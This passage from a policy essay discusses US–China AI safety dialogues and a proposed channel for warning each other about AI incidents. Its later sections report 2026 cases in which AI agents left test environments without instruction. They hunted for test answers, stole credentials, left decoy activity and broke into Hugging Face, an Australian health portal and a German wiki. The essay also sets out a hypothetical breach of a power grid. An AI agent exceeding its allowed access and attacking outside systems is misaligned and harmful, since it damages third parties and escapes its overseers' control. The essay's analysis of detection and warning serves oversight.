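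Company commitments have a similar record. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu signed the scientists' red lines in March 2024, and the company joined the international safety commitments made in Seoul that May. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. It also noted that Chinese companies had renewed their domestic promises with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but without DeepSeek. By September 2026, two and a half years after its head signed the red lines, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was releasing a new model in stages, according to Concordia AI, which is the kind of caution the scientists wanted.

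Standards work is one example of how people carry ideas from one setting to another. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chaired the first meeting of a Chinese standards group on AI safety. He called for work on frontier risks and suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China. If the group's standards include tests from the framework that his laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, readers could trace those tests to their source, which is rarely possible with a general principle.

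### How many dialogues there are, and who attends

In May 2024, Concordia AI's database of unofficial dialogues between China and Western countries listed eight that had focused on AI since 2022, two of them mainly about frontier safety. The eight included both Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues, and each series seems to have been counted once, however often it met. Concordia AI put the number of US–Chinese dialogues on all subjects at 40 or more. In September 2026, Kimmel cited a newer Concordia AI count of 12 Track II dialogues. The rise from eight to 12 may partly reflect different rules for what to include, and neither figure covers secret dialogues.

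The number of dialogues is a poor guide to how many people take part. At least four scholars contributed to both Tsinghua's March 2026 report and its June report. Founders Pledge has helped fund both the Brookings dialogue and the series that met in Thailand. If several dialogues make the same recommendation, it may come from one small circle. Participants reply that frank conversation depends on a stable group, and Xiao says that Tsinghua draws on nearly 30 experts, many of whom contribute without attending every round.

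Unofficial dialogues also lack some of the people who know most about current models. Concordia AI found that participants were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and company staff. An article in China-US Focus makes the same criticism and warns that this mix can narrow the discussion to geopolitics. A retired general can explain how an army would react to an accident, but may not know whether the newest models can detect when they are being tested.

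Some dialogues do include companies. In October 2025 former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). They discussed AI and semiconductors and wrote recommendations for both governments. Meserole left Brookings and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, the American developers' industry body, so at least one veteran of the talks has close contact with the companies. But company employees who attend cannot freely discuss unreleased models, which limits how much current knowledge they can share.

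### Is unmeasured influence worth paying for?

The few attempts to measure the effect of unofficial talks are not much help. Founders Pledge cites a study of conflict mediation in which official efforts were about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial ones accompanied them. But the charity calls this weak evidence, because people may organise unofficial talks mostly in conflicts that were easier to settle anyway. Its case for funding such talks is that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, so even a small chance of influencing two governments could justify the expense. That argument would support almost any cheap meeting with important people, so a funder still needs a reason to think that a particular dialogue reaches someone who can act.

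Edelman defends unofficial dialogue by arguing that officials lack the time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore ideas for them. This is plausible for a new subject but less convincing once the ideas have been explored. Xiao herself wrote in a September 2026 article for Tsinghua CISS that experts had already discussed many of the technical issues and that the main obstacle was now political. Another round of talks among the same experts would do little to remove that obstacle. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have given a "green light".

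Critics also worry that governments can point to scholars' meetings as proof of good intentions while doing nothing themselves. The two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years after Geneva, while Brookings and Tsinghua kept meeting. But there is little sign that the unofficial talks caused the gap, and without them the two countries would probably have talked less. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the official dialogue, but it did not do so until 2026.

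The talks also did not stop either government from acting at home. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made there for now. China revised its safety framework during those years, and the United States expanded its testing. A dialogue might therefore have more effect by giving a Chinese standards writer or an American tester a better method than by producing a sentence for two presidents to endorse.

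Organisers of unofficial dialogues could make any effect on government policy easier to check. They could archive dated copies of their memos and recommendations, sealed for ten years if necessary, and record which officials received them. Funders could pay a historian who took no part in the talks to interview those officials later.

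## Whether a warning channel would work in a crisis

A channel for warnings about AI incidents would have to work within hours, whereas unofficial talks can take years to influence a government. In September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up such a channel, after a summer in which AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers.

### The intrusions of 2026

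On 16 July the AI platform Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents carried out the whole attack, stealing passwords and access keys and moving between groups of servers over a weekend. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but could not identify the model behind them. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

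The agents belonged to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were taking a test of hacking skill and had searched other companies' systems for answers, though no human had told them to. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company disclosed the incident publicly the next day. One of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious the May incident was. Information that did not reach the right people inside one company would have had little chance of reaching a foreign government.

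Australia waited much longer for a warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a government health statistics portal. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but it did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. It wrote to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

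OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face case on 24 July, it did not yet know that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

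OpenAI's agents also used American government websites in unexpected ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI says its models interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways* reports that Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI, found signs of a failed attempt to hack an Education Department site. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments, but could not clearly trace some of it to OpenAI. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of affected organisations, including some government bodies, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI generally withholds their names, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were Chinese.

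### Accident or attack

If the same agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, its investigators would have struggled to tell the accident from an attack. They could probably have traced some of the activity to American servers, but spies and criminals rent those too. The agents' interest in the answers to a hacking test would have pointed to an accident. But they also stole passwords and copied private data, as spies do, and Hugging Face had to separate the real damage from decoy activity. Investigators who found decoys would reasonably suspect a planned operation.

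The AI company has better evidence, including the instructions it gave the agents and their written reasoning. OpenAI published extracts of reasoning about whether attacking Hugging Face was within the agents' task. But a government that had planned an attack could invent such records afterwards. The victim can check the company's list of the agents' actions against its own logs. A match would show whose agents they were, but not who gave the orders.

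The sender's next actions are harder to fake. If it stops the agents, lists every password they took and explains which flaws they used, the victim can lock them out. A spy agency would be reluctant to do this because it would lose its access, although it might give up one break-in to protect another.

Tests by governments make the problem worse. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents it was testing, built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had taken unauthorised actions outside the tests. One created fake online identities to try to get into secure systems, according to Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. If an agent escaped from a similar US government test and reached a Chinese network, the intrusion really would have come from the US government, and the true explanation that the agent had escaped from a test would sound like an excuse.

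### What the channel still has to specify

In September the two governments announced the channel in nearly identical words, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The table compares these announcements with what a duty officer would need to know.

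| Question | Announced | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | "Serious" incidents | A definition, and whether near misses count |
| Who decides to send a warning? | Nothing | Whether a senior official must approve each one |
| Who answers? | Nothing | Which agency, and whether it has staff at night |
| How fast? | "Promptly" | A deadline, and when the clock starts |
| What evidence goes with it? | Nothing | Logs, addresses, stolen passwords, details of flaws |
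| How does the government hear from the company? | Nothing | Whether the company must report, and to whom |
| What may the receiver do with it? | Nothing | Whether it may publish the warning or use it for spying |

Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That would exclude minor faults, but people often cannot tell at first whether a fault is minor. OpenAI says it used to treat misbehaving models largely as a research question and write about them in its technical reports. It handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident because the models had harmed another company, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

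OpenAI also admitted in September that it had not publicly disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The episode was too minor to justify an urgent call to a president, but it was an early sign that agents were using outside websites in ways nobody intended. A channel limited to national security threats would have missed it. The two governments could use the urgent line for intrusions that are still going on and send each other a monthly list of less serious cases.

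A deadline for sending warnings matters less than how soon the company discovers the breach. OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the breach and 29 days after recording it. A rule requiring a warning within a day of discovery would have cut those 29 days to one at most, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that earlier delay, governments would have to make companies monitor their agents more closely.

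Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the plan lacked private-sector involvement. Without it, the governments could have a working channel but no information to send. China's rule that companies report flaws in their own products within two days may not apply when an AI agent escapes and exploits a flaw in someone else's software.

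The presidents had little time to settle such details in Shenzhen in November. Their meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, farm exports and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Detailed rules may also meet resistance in Washington, where White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An agreement on which office answers the telephone should survive that objection, since it would give no international body any power.

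### When earlier calls went unanswered

The United States and China already have emergency phone lines, but Chinese officials have often not answered them. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said its planners had used a faulty map, but many people in China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. According to The Straits Times, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the bombing, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for about a week, although the two had a direct line.

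In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days after they made an emergency landing. American diplomats again struggled to reach senior Chinese officials by phone in the first hours.

In August 2022 China suspended several military dialogues over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Six months later the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two armed forces had set up for crises. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese side did not connect the call. Beijing later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

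These failures had little to do with equipment. Chinese officials may have needed their leaders' permission to speak, or thought that taking the call would look like accepting the American version of events. The embassy bombing is the most worrying precedent for AI because the Americans had caused the harm and were trying to explain that it was a mistake. Washington would be in the same position if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese system.

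A written message would avoid part of the problem, because a government can read one without agreeing to talk. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened centres that sent each other notices of missile launches in fixed formats. An AI channel could work similarly, with an automatic receipt so the sender at least knew the message had arrived.

The armed forces are working on their own arrangements. Officials from both defence ministries met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 as the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. The two countries are preparing a memorandum on crisis communication. UA.News calls the meeting the group's first, while China's defence ministry counts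 it as the fourth, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). It was probably the first since the September summit.

Neither account of the meeting mentions AI. The military line would be the natural choice if an AI-enabled weapon went wrong, but the agents of 2026 came from private companies and broke into civilian systems. The Treasury leads the AI dialogue for the United States, so an official with an urgent warning might not know which line to use. Sending the warning on both would be sensible, as long as the two messages agreed.

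### An incident hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, an American company's AI agents break into the network of a power company in eastern China during a test. It is Friday evening in California and Saturday morning in Beijing.

| Hour | Beijing time | What happens | How the warning could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday 10:00 | The agents get into the network | Neither company knows |
| 3 | 13:00 | The power company sees someone copying passwords and calls the police | The police suspect a foreign spy agency |
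| 6 | 16:00 | An alarm goes off at the AI company, where it is midnight | Delay: the engineer on call thinks it is a software fault |
| 10 | 20:00 | The engineer finds out where the agents are, stops them and wakes the managers | Delay: lawyers discuss liability and export rules |
| 14 | Sunday 00:00 | The company tells the US government | Exploitation: a spy agency wants to study the way in before anyone warns China |
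| 20 | 06:00 | Washington sends a warning | Delay: the duty officer in Beijing may not reply without permission |
| 24 | 10:00 | Chinese engineers disconnect a control computer as a precaution, and a district loses power | Disbelief: the warning now looks like a cover story |
| 30 | 16:00 | Beijing asks for the model's complete records | Exploitation: they would show what an unreleased model can do |
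| 36 | 22:00 | Washington sends addresses, times and a list of stolen passwords, which match the power company's logs | Disbelief: Chinese officials still cannot tell who gave the orders |

These timings are generous. The imaginary company notices its escaped agents after six hours, while OpenAI took eight days.

The most useful change would be to send a short first message at about hour 11. It could say that an American company had stopped its agents after they entered a network in China, list the internet addresses they had used, and say when more information would follow. The power company could then have looked for those addresses before anyone disconnected a computer. Beijing would also have received the explanation before the blackout, when it would have been easier to believe.

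To send the first message that early, the AI company would have to report before it was sure of the facts, and an official in Washington would need permission to forward the report without a long meeting. Some warnings would be wrong. The receiver would need a few hours to check a false alarm about an intrusion, which seems acceptable, but if false alarms were frequent, the duty officer would learn to ignore the line. The second message could list the stolen passwords and the flaws. Neither message would need to include the model's test scores or its complete reasoning, which would be most useful to a competitor.

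### Whether regular contact must come first

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The imaginary incident partly supports this. If technical staff on both sides had already practised comparing logs, they could have matched the addresses in minutes. A Chinese duty officer who had handled dozens of routine messages would also be less likely to freeze when a real warning arrived.

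Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the two sides can set up the channel before they trust each other. He told The Straits Times that they need only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. Named contacts, agreed categories of incidents and emergency procedures would then help them establish the facts and each other's intentions early in a crisis. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, expects the dialogue as a whole to produce substantive results only once there is mutual trust.

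The American and Chinese governments can practise using a warning channel without trusting each other. Operators of the line between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages during the Cold War. American and Chinese staff could send a harmless message every day and rehearse their response to a simulated intrusion twice a year, using invented logs. These tests would take little effort and would show whether anyone answers outside working hours.

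Regular contact has not always helped, though. The two armed forces agreed in 1998 to hold talks on safety at sea and in the air, but after the collision near Hainan three years later, American diplomats could not get their calls answered. China cancelled the talks in 2022 in response to Pelosi's visit. They have since resumed, with meetings in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November. An AI channel would be more reliable if both presidents promised in writing to keep it open during disputes over Taiwan or trade, although nobody could force them to keep the promise.

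### What a warning gives away

Officials on both sides may also hesitate to use the channel because a warning exposes a weakness. If Washington told Beijing about escaped agents, it would reveal that an American company had lost control of its model and that the model could break into a particular kind of system. If Beijing reported an intrusion, it would reveal what its defenders could detect and perhaps an unfixed flaw that American hackers might use elsewhere in China. Chinese officials have reason to worry about this. As Chow reported, former American officials have said publicly that they value AI talks for what the talks reveal about Chinese vulnerabilities.

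A first message with few details reduces this risk, and the victim may already know about the break-in, as Hugging Face did. The problem is harder when the victim has noticed nothing, as in the Australian case. The government whose company caused the breach could then fix the problem at home and reveal nothing to its rival. A promise to warn would be most valuable in such cases, but a government would also be most tempted to break it.

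Silence is risky too, because outsiders often find what a company has not disclosed. Independent researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki by rebuilding deleted pages from its edit history. If Chinese investigators found traces of American agents in a power company's network months after the event, they would ask why nobody had warned them and be much less likely to believe it was an accident.
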